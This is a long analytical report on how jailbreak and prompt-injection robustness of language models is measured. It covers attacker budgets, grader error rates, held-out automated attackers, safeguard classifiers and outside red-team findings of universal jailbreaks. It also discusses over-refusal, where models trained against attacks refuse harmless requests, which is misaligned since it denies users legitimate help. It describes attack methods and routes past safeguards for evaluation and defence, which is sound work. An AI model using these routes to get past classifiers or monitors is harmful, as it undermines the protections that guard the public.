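Wallace and colleagues warn that models trained on a limited set of attacks can quickly overfit to its patterns and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. A model trained on one attacker's conversations may learn patterns specific to that attacker, such as its most common openings or how it responds to a refusal. The model's score against that attacker would then rise even if it were no harder for a different attacker to jailbreak.

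A held-out attacker, whose outputs the developer has kept out of the model's training, makes this less likely. The more it differs from the attackers used in training, the stronger the evidence from the test. For prompt injection, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red attacks and tested it on the stronger half, so the test attacks were new to the model but came from an attacker used in its training. OpenAI also held out whole datasets and one domain, software work by AI agents, which is a harder test of whether the training carries over.

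OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. In Wallace and colleagues' tests with held-out indirect attacks, GPT-5.6's success rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Those attacks were of a different kind and deliberately difficult, so the gap does not measure overfitting. But the 0.05% figure alone gives too favourable an impression of the model.

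Half of the prompts in each of Astra's static jailbreak evaluations came from an attacker that supplied no training data. The multiturn attackers were all held out from training too, and OpenAI describes them as "quite different" from those used in training. OpenAI considers Astra's improvement against them promising evidence that the model's robustness generalises. It is stronger evidence than improvement against familiar attackers would be, though only OpenAI can judge how different the two groups are.

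Holding out an attacker does not make a test fully independent. If developers check the held-out score while choosing between versions of a model, they may favour versions that happen to do well against that attacker. Developers also can't train the model on the attacks they reserve for testing, and the strongest attacks are often the most useful for training.

### Repeatability and human inventiveness

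OpenAI says that exercises with human attackers are too slow and produce too few attacks to supply the volume and variety that training needs. For evaluation, automation is useful because a fixed attacker avoids the changes in staff and experience that make human results hard to compare, and because it can run enough conversations to detect a small difference between two models.

Automated attackers can already do far better than people on set tasks. In a recreation of a 2025 prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. GPT-5.5, which lacked GPT-Red's special training, roughly matched the humans when it had to write its attack without access to the target, but did much better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them. This suggests that much of the advantage came from adapting to the target's replies,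 as it probably did for Scale's human red-teamers.

The contest fixed the scenarios and goals in advance, which suits an automated attacker. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red did not explore. Automated attackers can still find new types of attack within a set task. An early version of GPT-Red found a type of prompt injection that imitates the target's own reasoning and worked over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. Other researchers discovered the same type independently. But people had decided what the attacker could change and what counted as a failure, and an attacker is not trained to look for harm that its reward leaves out.

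An attacker built from human testers' findings starts with their ideas. It can vary those ideas and apply them to new goals, but a model could improve steadily against it and still be vulnerable to an approach nobody at the company has thought of. A fixed attacker is therefore better for comparing two models, while new human testing is more likely to find a weakness that both share. OpenAI plans to continue human and third-party red-teaming alongside GPT-Red.

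The developer may also be the only one who can repeat the evaluation. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that its abilities don't reach people who would misuse them. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from running the same attacker on another company's model or checking OpenAI's results. *MT-JailBench* has public code that anyone can rerun, but developers can also train against public attacks.

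## Scoring: attacker budget and worst-case success

An attacker who fails once can usually try again, so a model that resists 95% of attempts will block fewer than 95% of an attacker's goals. The size of the gap depends on the attacker budget and on how the model's failures are distributed across those goals. The grader's mistakes also accumulate as the budget grows.

### Two ways to count the same test

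Suppose a test has G harmful goals and allows the attacker n attempts at each one. In a multiturn test, an attempt is a whole conversation. The attack success rate at budget n is the share of goals for which at least one attempt obtained harmful help:

ASR(n) = (goals with at least one harmful attempt out of n) / G

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name can mislead, because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed, while published rates usually give the share of goals achieved. The two rates are guaranteed to be equal only when the attacker gets one attempt per goal.

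The worst-case defender success rate counts the remaining goals:

D(n) = (goals with no harmful attempt out of n) / G = 1 − ASR(n)

OpenAI reports this measure for its multiturn test. The model succeeds at budget n only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attacks, so one failure in 50 attacks counts the same as 50 failures. "Worst case" here means the worst of the tester's attempts, and a better attacker might have found something worse.

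### How the budget changes the score

If a model resists each attempt independently with the same probability p, it resists all n attempts in the attacker's budget with probability p<sup>n</sup>. The table shows this probability for three values of p.

| Defence rate per attempt (p) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
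| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Suppose the old model is in the first row and the new one in the second. The improvement is 4 percentage points at one attempt, 31 at ten and 53 at 50, then shrinks to 36 at 100 as both models' scores approach zero. A developer that publishes the result for only one budget can make the gain look small or large, which is a good reason to publish the whole curve, as OpenAI does.

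Even without a jailbreak, a model's first refusal can be weak evidence that it will keep refusing the same request. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small and now old model from Meta. With one reply per request, none of their three graders found a harmful reply. With 100 replies per request, their strictest grader found at least one harmful reply for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand found one for about 42%.

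Comparisons of attack success rates are misleading when the attack budgets differ. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a 2023 paper that claimed a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 tries at each prompt, while the older one had a single try. A method that succeeds on 1% of tries has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

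The formula approximates how the attacker's budget affects survival, but real attempts rarely meet its assumptions. If an attacker learns from each failure, later attempts are more likely to succeed, and survival falls below p<sup>n</sup>. Survival stays above p<sup>n</sup> when an attacker keeps repeating one approach, because those attempts tend to all fail or all succeed against a given goal.

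### Why an average misleads

The formula also assumes that every goal is equally well defended. Suppose instead that a model resists every attempt on half of the goals and 90% of attempts on the other half. Its average defence rate is 0.95, so the formula gives a survival rate of 0.60 at ten attempts. The correct calculation averages the survival rates of the two halves, which are 1 and 0.9<sup>10</sup> (about 0.35), and gives about 0.67. At 50 attempts, the formula gives 0.08 and the correct calculation gives 0.50.

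The error is always in this direction. When p differs between goals, the average of p<sup>n</sup> is higher than the average p raised to the power n, because the well-defended goals hold up however many attempts there are.

Allowing more attempts can reverse a ranking. Suppose Model A resists 95% of attempts on every goal, while Model B resists every attempt on half of the goals and 88% of attempts on the rest, for an average of 94%. Model A does better on a single attempt, but Model B resists all ten of ten attempts on 64% of goals, compared with 60% for Model A. Neither comparison is enough to determine which model is safer. Someone whose goal falls in Model B's weaker half will succeed within ten attempts about 72% of the time, so a developer should also publish results by category of harm.

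Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They sampled 49 replies to each of 100 harmful prompts from Llama 2 chat models, under each of 49 decoding settings. The share of single replies that were harmful stayed near 20% under most settings, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful reply in 49 rose as the settings became more random. Under the less random settings, many prompts had almost no chance of success. More randomness gave a number of them a small chance, which could produce at least one harmful reply over 49 tries. Other prompts became less likely to succeed, which kept the average level. The study compared different settings of the same models, but a new generation could differ from an old one in the same way.

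### Estimating the curve from recorded attempts

A developer can measure survival at ten attempts more efficiently by recording N attempts at each goal, with N larger than ten, and calculating the whole curve from them. Making exactly ten attempts at each goal would give a noisy result and no information about larger budgets.

Researchers who test code-writing models have the same problem with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs written by the model passes its tests. They generate more than k programs and work out how often a random selection of k would include a working one. For jailbreaks, the calculation is how often a random selection of n attempts would include no harmful one. If c of the N attempts at a goal were harmful, the estimate for that goal is:

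S(n) = C(N − c, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator is the number of sets of n recorded attempts, and the numerator is the number of those sets with no harmful attempt. Averaging S(n) over the goals gives the estimate of D(n).

If one of a goal's 20 recorded attempts is harmful, half of all possible sets of ten attempts include it, so estimated survival at ten is 0.50. With independent attempts, this method is right on average over many repetitions of the test. Raising the observed defence rate, 19 out of 20, to the tenth power gives 0.60. This tends to overstate survival, for the same reason that overall survival across goals with unequal defence rates is higher than a calculation from their average defence rate would give.

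The method cannot estimate results for a budget larger than N, and it can easily miss rare failures. A model with a defence rate of 0.94 on a goal would still get through 50 attempts without a failure about one time in 20, and would then get a perfect score. The method also assumes that the attempts are interchangeable. They aren't if the attacker learns from one attempt to the next, and the tester then has to run the full sequence several times. OpenAI defines its measure in the Astra system card but doesn't explain how it estimates the curve.

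Making more attempts at each goal does not make up for testing too few goals. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) calculates that 313 prompts are enough to place an average score within about 0.05 of the true value with 90% confidence, but considers that too few for a definitive measure of a model's robustness. Published error bars can also be too narrow. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that the intervals on its capability tests include chance variation between attempts at the same problem but not all the variation between problems. The intervals are most likely to be too narrow when there are few attempts and the pass rate is close to 0% or 100%, and a very robust model will be close to 100% on most goals.

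### When the grader is wrong

A goal counts as broken if the grader wrongly flags even one attempt. If we assume for illustration that a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe attempts and that its mistakes are independent, a model that never gives harmful help can be expected to score 0.90 at ten attempts and 0.61 at 50, and no model can be expected to do better. Nguyen and colleagues make the same calculation for the attacker's success rate, with about 39.5% of goals counted as broken when none were.

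Graders also miss real jailbreaks. If f is the share of safe attempts that the grader wrongly flags and m is the share of harmful ones that it misses, the grader will pass a single attempt with probability:

q = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)m

Measured survival is then q<sup>n</sup> instead of p<sup>n</sup>. Consider two models with defence rates of 0.99 and 0.999, whose true scores at 50 attempts are 0.61 and 0.95. With f at 1% and m at 10%, their measured scores would be 0.39 and 0.58. Both are too low, and the gap between the models shrinks from 35 percentage points to 19.

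OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) warns that scores will vary more at a high attacker budget because the model and the grader must both be robust in every scenario. For example, when the defence rate is near 0.99, changing it by 0.1 percentage points moves the score by about one point at ten attempts and three points at 50. That change could come from the model, the grader or luck in the sampling, and the final score doesn't show which.

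Grading mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. A grader may misread one kind of safe reply every time it appears. The false alarms would then be concentrated in a few goals and raise the measured success rate less overall, but they would affect some models more than others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite the case of Claude 2.1, which had an unusual way of responding safely that two graders often mistook for a jailbreak, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

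A grader's overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. In a hypothetical case from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful help in half of the attacks, and the grader is about 80% accurate on both. But its errors lean towards flagging one model's replies and passing the other's, so it reports success rates of 60% and 46%. They also cite real results in which changing the grader reversed the order of two models. A rule-based grader gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT grader gave 64% and 36%.

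Grader errors have affected OpenAI's own model comparisons. GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant on a static jailbreak test, and OpenAI attributed some of the errors to the grader and the rest to what appeared to be a real regression. Having people check every flagged conversation would remove most false alarms, and a robust model produces few flags to check. However, these checks would not catch jailbreaks that the grader missed.

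### Broken rules and useful help

Graders also differ in what they look for. The crudest graders search for refusal phrases and count any reply without one as a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. Across three small models, this kind of grader gave the attack a success rate of 96.0%, while a grader that looked for useful content gave it 2.7%. They also reviewed 50 replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

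Policy-based graders check whether the reply contains anything that the developer's rules forbid. OpenAI used them for the static jailbreak test of GPT-5.2. Harm-based graders, like those in OpenAI's multiturn test, check whether the reply would meaningfully help someone cause harm. A vague, useless answer to a dangerous question might break a policy but pass a harm-based test. For some harms, such as harassment, the two approaches differ little because the text itself does the damage. Instructions for a crime have to be specific and correct to help anyone, so they are harder for a harm-based grader to assess.

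The best-known method for grading usefulness is StrongREJECT. Souly and colleagues developed it after trying to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for a translation attack on GPT-4 and getting mostly empty or incoherent replies. A grader model reads the forbidden request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. The method converts both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and combines them:

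score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal sets the first term, and therefore the whole score, to zero. If the grader rates a reply 4 for being specific and 3 for being convincing, those ratings convert to 0.75 and 0.5, and the reply scores their average, 0.625. The grader is instructed to ignore warnings and disclaimers in most cases and to treat a reply with no specific help as a refusal. An important gap is that a wrong answer can score high if it is specific and convincing.

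To check the method, Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 replies from four models and took the median rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by an average of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT's typical error per reply was 0.08. It gave replies that people considered completely harmless an average score of 0.04, which is not the share of those replies it would flag.

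They also found that the cruder graders exaggerate partly because an attack can get past a model's refusal and also make its answer worse. They ran 37 jailbreaks on a model with no safety training, which would answer harmful requests anyway, and the jailbreaks that were best at getting past refusals in other models tended to make its answers worse.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders with human labels on two datasets and reported false-alarm rates. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate. It wrongly flagged 5.8% of failed jailbreaks in one dataset and 3.9% in the other. StrongREJECT came second, agreeing with people on 89.5% and 93.0% of replies in the two datasets. A simpler grader from JailbreakBench agreed with people on 85.5% of replies in the second dataset, but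 about a third of the replies it flagged in that dataset were not jailbreaks.

If a grader wrongly flagged 3.9% of safe attempts in a budget test, a perfect model would score 0.67 at ten attempts and only 0.14 at 50. The true effect should be much smaller, because the second dataset leaves out refusals and keeps the replies that are hardest to judge, whereas a robust model mostly refuses plainly. The 3.9% also comes from only about ten mistakes. The JADES team created the first dataset, which may favour JADES, although JADES also led on the second. Even so, these results suggest that 1% is a reasonable false-alarm rate to assume for a good grader. A developer that publishes scores at high budgets should also publish its own grader's rate.

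Nguyen and colleagues recommend checking a grader on the complete procedure, including any step that picks the worst of many replies. A grader that does well on single replies may do badly when one mistake among 50 replies decides the result.

### Messages, conversations and goals

The same test can give very different scores depending on what counts as one result. Suppose a tester pursues ten goals with ten conversations each, every conversation contains ten replies, and 20 of the 100 conversations include one harmful reply. The attack success rate is then 2% per reply, 20% per conversation, and between 20% and 100% per goal, depending on how many goals those 20 conversations cover.

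- Counted by message, 980 of 1,000 replies are safe, for a score of 98%.
- Counted by conversation, 80 of 100 are safe, for a score of 80%.
- Counted by goal, the score is 80% if all the failures fall on two goals, and 0% if every goal has two of them.

OpenAI uses different units for different tests. For simulated conversations about mental health, it reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. For indirect prompt injection, it averages results over individual queries. The multiturn jailbreak score is much stricter because it requires every attempt in the budget to be safe. A 95% on one of these tests therefore isn't comparable to a 95% on another.

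Counting by message inflates robustness scores especially in multiturn jailbreaks, because many attacks open with harmless questions that the model answers safely whether or not it is robust. Adding five more harmless questions at the start would raise the score without making the model any harder to jailbreak.

Messages in one conversation are also not independent, because each depends on what came before. Yang and colleagues found with MTJ-Bench that after a jailbreak succeeds, further harmful answers often follow. To estimate how many independent messages would give the same information, statisticians divide the number of messages by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of messages per conversation and r is the correlation between their results. With ten messages per conversation and a correlation of 0.5, a thousand messages give about as much information as 180 independent ones. Results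 from conversations about the same goal are also correlated, though less strongly, and any test of whether one model beats another has to take this into account.

### Reporting over-refusal beside robustness

The worst-case score does not penalize a model for refusing everything, and developers have more reason to make models refuse as the attacker's budget grows. To score well at 50 attempts, a developer has to remove very rare failures, and the easiest way is to make the model refuse anything that resembles an attack.

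A separate over-refusal score can show when this has happened. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether a request was harmful before working on it. They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests and how often they refused the harmless ones in XSTest, a public test of over-refusal. OpenAI plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reports that Astra improved on both compared with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. But the chart covers difficult requests based on real traffic, not the multiturn jailbreak test. Astra's slightly lower score on harmless biology prompts shows that a model can improve overall while getting worse in one subject.

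The harmless requests should resemble the attacks in subject and length. Training against multiturn jailbreaks could make a model more likely to refuse in long conversations that move gradually into a sensitive subject, and a nursing student or a crime novelist might have the same kind of conversation. A test made of single harmless questions would not detect these refusals.

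## What testing without production classifiers isolates, and what it leaves out

An attack success rate can describe a trained model or the whole product built around it. OpenAI's multiturn test measures only the model. This makes it easier to attribute a change in the score to the model, but the score doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed against the product.

### Attributing a result to the model

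When an attack on a finished product fails, a tester who sees only the failure can't tell whether the model would have refused the attack. The model may have refused, but a classifier may instead have stopped a harmful answer the model had begun, or blocked the tester's message before the model replied.

Comparisons between generations have the same problem. If 10% of attacks succeed against the old product and 2% against the new one, the developer may have trained a more robust model or added a better classifier to a model that is no more robust. Testing both models with the classifiers off rules out the second explanation. The attackers, the grader or the settings could still have changed, but the developer can hold those fixed.

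A full-system test could have shown an improvement for both GPT-5.6 and Astra without revealing that the two improvements had different causes. OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, yet Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on the model-only multiturn test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the work for GPT-5.6 went mainly into the system around the model, including the new activation classifiers, and that the company then invested further in the model itself for Astra.

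In a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, Astra with safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. OpenAI notes that the test counts blocked exchanges and the model's own refusals together, so either could account for the higher refusal rate.

Developers can also adjust a classifier without retraining the model. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that its cyber classifiers block as a precaution. It made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more false alarms, and it expects to keep changing the classifiers after release. A full-system score may therefore be out of date a month after the test, even if the model hasn't changed.

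OpenAI acknowledges that its own test measures "one layer of robustness". It also runs its tests of disallowed content without system-level safeguards, to check that the model's underlying behaviour is acceptable. Those tests reveal failures that a good classifier would have hidden, and that developers can train the model to avoid.

### How the layers combine

An attack on the product succeeds only if the model complies and the classifiers fail to stop the answer. The chance of this is:

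P(system fails) = P(model complies) × P(classifiers miss | model complies)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the model complies with 20% of attacks and the classifiers miss 5% of the resulting harmful answers. Out of 1,000 attacks, 200 get past the model and 10 of those also get past the classifiers, so the system fails 1% of the time.

It is hard to know whether 5% is the right miss rate. Developers usually measure a classifier on its own test set, which may contain mostly plain harmful requests, but the correct rate for the formula is the miss rate on attacks that have already fooled the model. Whatever made those attacks look harmless to the model may also make them look harmless to the classifiers. If the classifiers miss 30% of them, the system fails 6% of the time, six times the rate in the first calculation.

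The difference grows as the attacker makes more attempts. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 50 has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once against a system that fails 1% of the time, and about a 95% chance against one that fails 6% of the time.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6's monitoring system suggest how much two checks' mistakes can overlap. On the difficult cybersecurity test set, the system missed 25.1% of cases when judging prompts and 20.2% when judging the model's output. If those mistakes were independent, both checks would miss only about 5% of cases. The overall miss rate was 19.4%, so judging the prompt as well added little. This assumes the overall figure counts a case as caught if either check flags it, which OpenAI does not state. Two checks within one monitoring system also probably have more in common than a model and a classifier do.

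Developers try to keep safety layers from making the same mistakes. OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on Anthropic's newer classifiers, compared a probe that reads the protected model's activations with two classifiers that are separate models. The probe's ranking of jailbreak attempts by harmfulness matched the better classifier's less closely than the two classifiers' rankings matched each other. Combining the probe with the better classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone.

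That result concerns overlap between detectors and does not measure how often a detector fails when the model's training has also failed. A probe might be especially likely to fail in those cases, because it reads the activations of the model under attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their probes labelled less of a harmful reply as harmful when the reply followed a long Crescendo conversation.

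OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) provides some encouraging evidence about this overlap. It reports that experts who kept attacking the biology safeguards got past the model's training, but the reasoning classifier identified the high-priority jailbreaks they found. OpenAI gives no rate, so this doesn't supply the number missing from the formula.

The overlap also determines whether a more robust model makes the product more robust. If a new model complies with half as many attacks as the old one, but the classifiers already caught all the attacks it newly refuses, the same attacks still succeed against the product.

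| Case | Model complies | Classifiers miss, given compliance | System fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, few shared weaknesses | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Old model, many shared weaknesses | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| New model, same classifiers and weaknesses | 10% | 60% | 6% |

In the last row, the model-only score has improved by ten percentage points, but the product is no safer. The classifiers haven't got worse, but their miss rate has doubled because the new model now refuses the attacks they used to catch. The opposite can also happen if the new model learns to refuse exactly the attacks the classifiers miss.

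### The same attacks with and without classifiers

If a tester adds a classifier that can only block to a fixed set of attacks and replies, the attack success rate cannot rise, because the classifier may stop an attack that had succeeded but can't turn a refusal into harmful help.

OpenAI ran a comparison of this kind on GPT-5.6 Sol, using the best universal jailbreak its automated search found. A universal jailbreak works on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI measured success by the share of tasks the model solved on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. With blocking off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak. With blocking on, it solved 10.0% at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response. The 0% result applies only to this attack, which OpenAI had just worked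 to defend against.

The rule is less reliable in a live multiturn test. An adaptive attacker may learn from a block and find an approach it would not otherwise have tried. A product may also do more than block requests. Claude Fable 5 was set up to pass blocked cyber requests to an older model, which could in principle give a harmful answer where Fable 5 would have refused.

A more serious limitation is that a model-only test may not contain the attacks that would beat the whole system. An attacker facing only the model has no reason to hide anything from a classifier. If the developer later replays the successful attacks against the full product, the classifiers may stop nearly all of them. The product will then look very secure, but an attacker targeting it would have looked for different attacks from the start.

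Attacks that get past classifiers often make the model's answers worse, and an attacker who faces only the model avoids this loss. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks of a kind that could get past Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. A test without classifiers may therefore exaggerate the quality of the help that an attacker could get from the product. But the size of the drop differed a lot between the two attacks, and the researchers expect that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

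### Tests of Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives one of the more detailed public accounts of a full-system test. In the final design, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, an activation probe sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier built from a smaller Claude model. The system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weight to determine whether to block the answer.

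Red-teamers tried to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues called a method a high-risk vulnerability if, according to a model grader, it drew answers at least half as good as an unguarded model's to more than five of the questions. The red-teamers found one such vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No method drew answers of that quality to all eight questions.

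During a month of testing on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the rate of false refusals was probably lower. The system needed 3.5% of the extra computation that the previous generation of classifiers required.

These results are good, but they don't show that the final design is more robust than the one before it. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final design, and five in 569,000 on the previous one. At the previous design's rate, they would have found between one and two in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is about what we would expect if nothing had improved. The final design compares better with the original classifiers, which had 13 in 695,000, or nearly four per 198,000, though these numbers are still small.

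The models also changed along with the classifiers. The original classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the two intermediate designs protected Claude Opus 4, and the final one protected Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 made little difference, because earlier work had found that the classifiers mostly determine how robust the whole system is. They may well be right, but testing each model without classifiers would have made it possible to check. They also changed the questions and the payments to red-teamers partway through the series.

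Whether testing finds a universal jailbreak depends on who does the testing. In the main test of the second-to-last design, no method got the model to answer all eight questions at the required level. Experts outside that programme later found universal jailbreaks for the same design, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

### UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's safeguards

The British government's testers at UK AISI have repeatedly jailbroken complete systems. For GPT-5.5, they found a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in multiturn tasks where the model worked as an agent. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work to develop. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't check whether the final setup worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

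UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, reporting jailbreaks to which OpenAI responded. It found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks reported to it, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. These findings are a useful check on the 0% result from OpenAI's automated search, because outside experts quickly found weaknesses in the same safeguards that stopped the company's best known attack.

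In the GPT-5.6 tests, UK AISI's testers had information that criminals would lack. They could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the exact wording of its policies, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An equally skilled outsider would probably have needed longer to find the same jailbreaks.

Account enforcement is another obstacle for a real attacker. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes earlier tests of biology safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, for which OpenAI turned off the system that bans accounts. By the end of that work, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to develop a universal attack, and it set off a large number of moderation flags in the process. With enforcement on, those flags would probably have led to a ban before the attacker had finished. A model-only test records only whether the attack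 eventually worked, not the flags it would have raised.

Full-system testing also found faults that testing the model alone could not have revealed. In the same project, UK AISI discovered configuration errors that let malicious content into or out of the product without triggering moderation. Better model training could not have fixed these errors.

Over a longer period, jailbreaks have tended to take more effort. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in the expert time needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on universal jailbreaks, Davies describes what is probably the same comparison as a rise from ten minutes to seven hours, and reports that testers still broke every system they tried. Davies attributes the gains to developers' investment in safeguards, because a model's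 general capability was only weakly related to how well it resisted. The total time doesn't separate the effect of training from that of classifiers, which a model-only test can help to do.

### What "the model alone" still includes

With the classifiers off, several other settings still affect the result. One is the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. OpenAI gave some earlier models extra cautious instructions to stop them overwriting a user's files, and tested those models with the instructions in place. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid the mistake without them. Comparing the published scores for that behaviour therefore means comparing models that had the extra instructions with one that was trained to do without them. A jailbreak test could have the same problem if a developer moved a safety instruction from the prompt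 into training, or the reverse.

Different reasoning effort settings can also confound a comparison between two models, even with every classifier off. OpenAI's recent models reason before answering, and users can choose how much. OpenAI trains the models to consider its safety policies as they reason, so a model with more time to think might notice where a conversation is heading. It might also be better at completing a harmful task once it has agreed to help.

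Astra's model is harder to separate from the system around it. OpenAI trained it with a stricter refusal boundary that the company can turn on for accounts it considers high-risk. For cybersecurity, the stricter setting refuses most of the dual-use work (work that could help either an attacker or a defender) that the standard setting allows. The model learned these refusals in training, but a separate system turns them on based on the account. A model-only test at the standard setting will therefore underestimate the resistance a flagged attacker would meet, while a test at the strict setting would overestimate the resistance most people meet.

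OpenAI also loosens its safeguards for some users, so even a full-system score applies only to a particular kind of account. Under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted security workers, Astra completed 92% of tasks that involved building a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 2.4% under the standard safeguards.

Protection outside the model also varies by subject and product. The two-stage monitoring system that OpenAI describes for GPT-5.6 covers biological, chemical and cyber risks. Sol and Terra, the larger models in that family, also had activation classifiers, but Luna, the smallest, did not. The model's own refusals probably matter more where there are fewer other safeguards, so a model-only score for requests about violence, for example, may be closer to what users experience than one for biology.

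### Open-weight models

A model-only score comes closest to real exposure when the developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then run the model on their own hardware. The developer may supply a classifier, but users can leave it out. The developer also has no account to ban and can't add new safeguards to copies that people already have.

Even then, the score is likely to be too optimistic. Someone with the weights can write the system prompt, make unlimited attempts in private, and use attacks that rely on the model's internal calculations. They can also train the model further so that it stops refusing, in which case they don't need a jailbreak. A conversation-based test of an open model measures how it responds to someone who chats with it without accessing its weights.

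The same reasoning applies to a stolen closed model. OpenAI protects its weights with access controls and other security measures, but the production classifiers would not stop a thief who got past those measures.

### Which figure matters for a release decision

One argument for giving more weight to full-system results is that attackers face the full system. OpenAI's threat model for biology also assumes that a dangerous user would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so the company worries less about a single answer that gets past a single layer. For cyberattacks, OpenAI expects a user to need dozens or hundreds of exchanges. Frequent refusals and account bans could make such a project impractical even if the model sometimes complied.

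GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 on how the model itself handles severe biology requests (0.943 compared with 0.958), and OpenAI released it with more external safeguards. A rule requiring every new model to beat the last on every model-only test would have blocked this release, even though the product may have been safer overall.

The argument for model-only results is that the outer layers can fail or be absent, as with UK AISI's configuration errors or any harm that the classifiers don't cover. The model's training may then be the only protection left. A developer that relied on classifiers to compensate for a weak model would have little protection if they failed, and might not notice the weakness until then.

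For a product that the developer hosts, the full-system result should count for more in the release decision, if skilled attackers had enough time and could adapt to the safeguards. A model-only result works better as a minimum standard and as a way to compare one generation's training with the next. For an open-weight release, the model-only result is the relevant one, and the developer should also test how the model behaves after people retrain it.

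A developer could learn more by recording whether the production classifiers would have stopped each attack that got past the model. This would give the miss rate for the formula. The developer could also test the old and new models with both the old and new classifiers to separate the two sources of improvement between generations. Activation classifiers would complicate this because OpenAI tunes them to each model. UK AISI's biology tests came close to this approach, since OpenAI selectively disabled some safeguards so that the testers could examine parts of the system. Most outside testers can't switch safeguards off.

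## OpenAI's published results from GPT-5 to GPT-6

Most public evidence about how well OpenAI's trained models resist jailbreaks comes from the company's own system cards. Between August 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI published jailbreak results for a series of releases, while also replacing the test, bringing in new attackers and changing its description of what counts as a failure.

The cards cover two lines of models. One line answers quickly, and OpenAI first called its models "main" and later "Instant". The other line reasons before answering, and most of its models have "Thinking" in their names. OpenAI normally compares a new model with the previous one in the same line. There is no GPT-5.3 Thinking or GPT-5.4 Instant, so the version numbers in each line have gaps.

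### A test that had become too easy

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes results from a test based on StrongREJECT. OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests from its own collection of disallowed content, then used its policy graders instead of StrongREJECT's grader to check whether each reply was unsafe.

The table gives the share of replies that the graders judged not unsafe.

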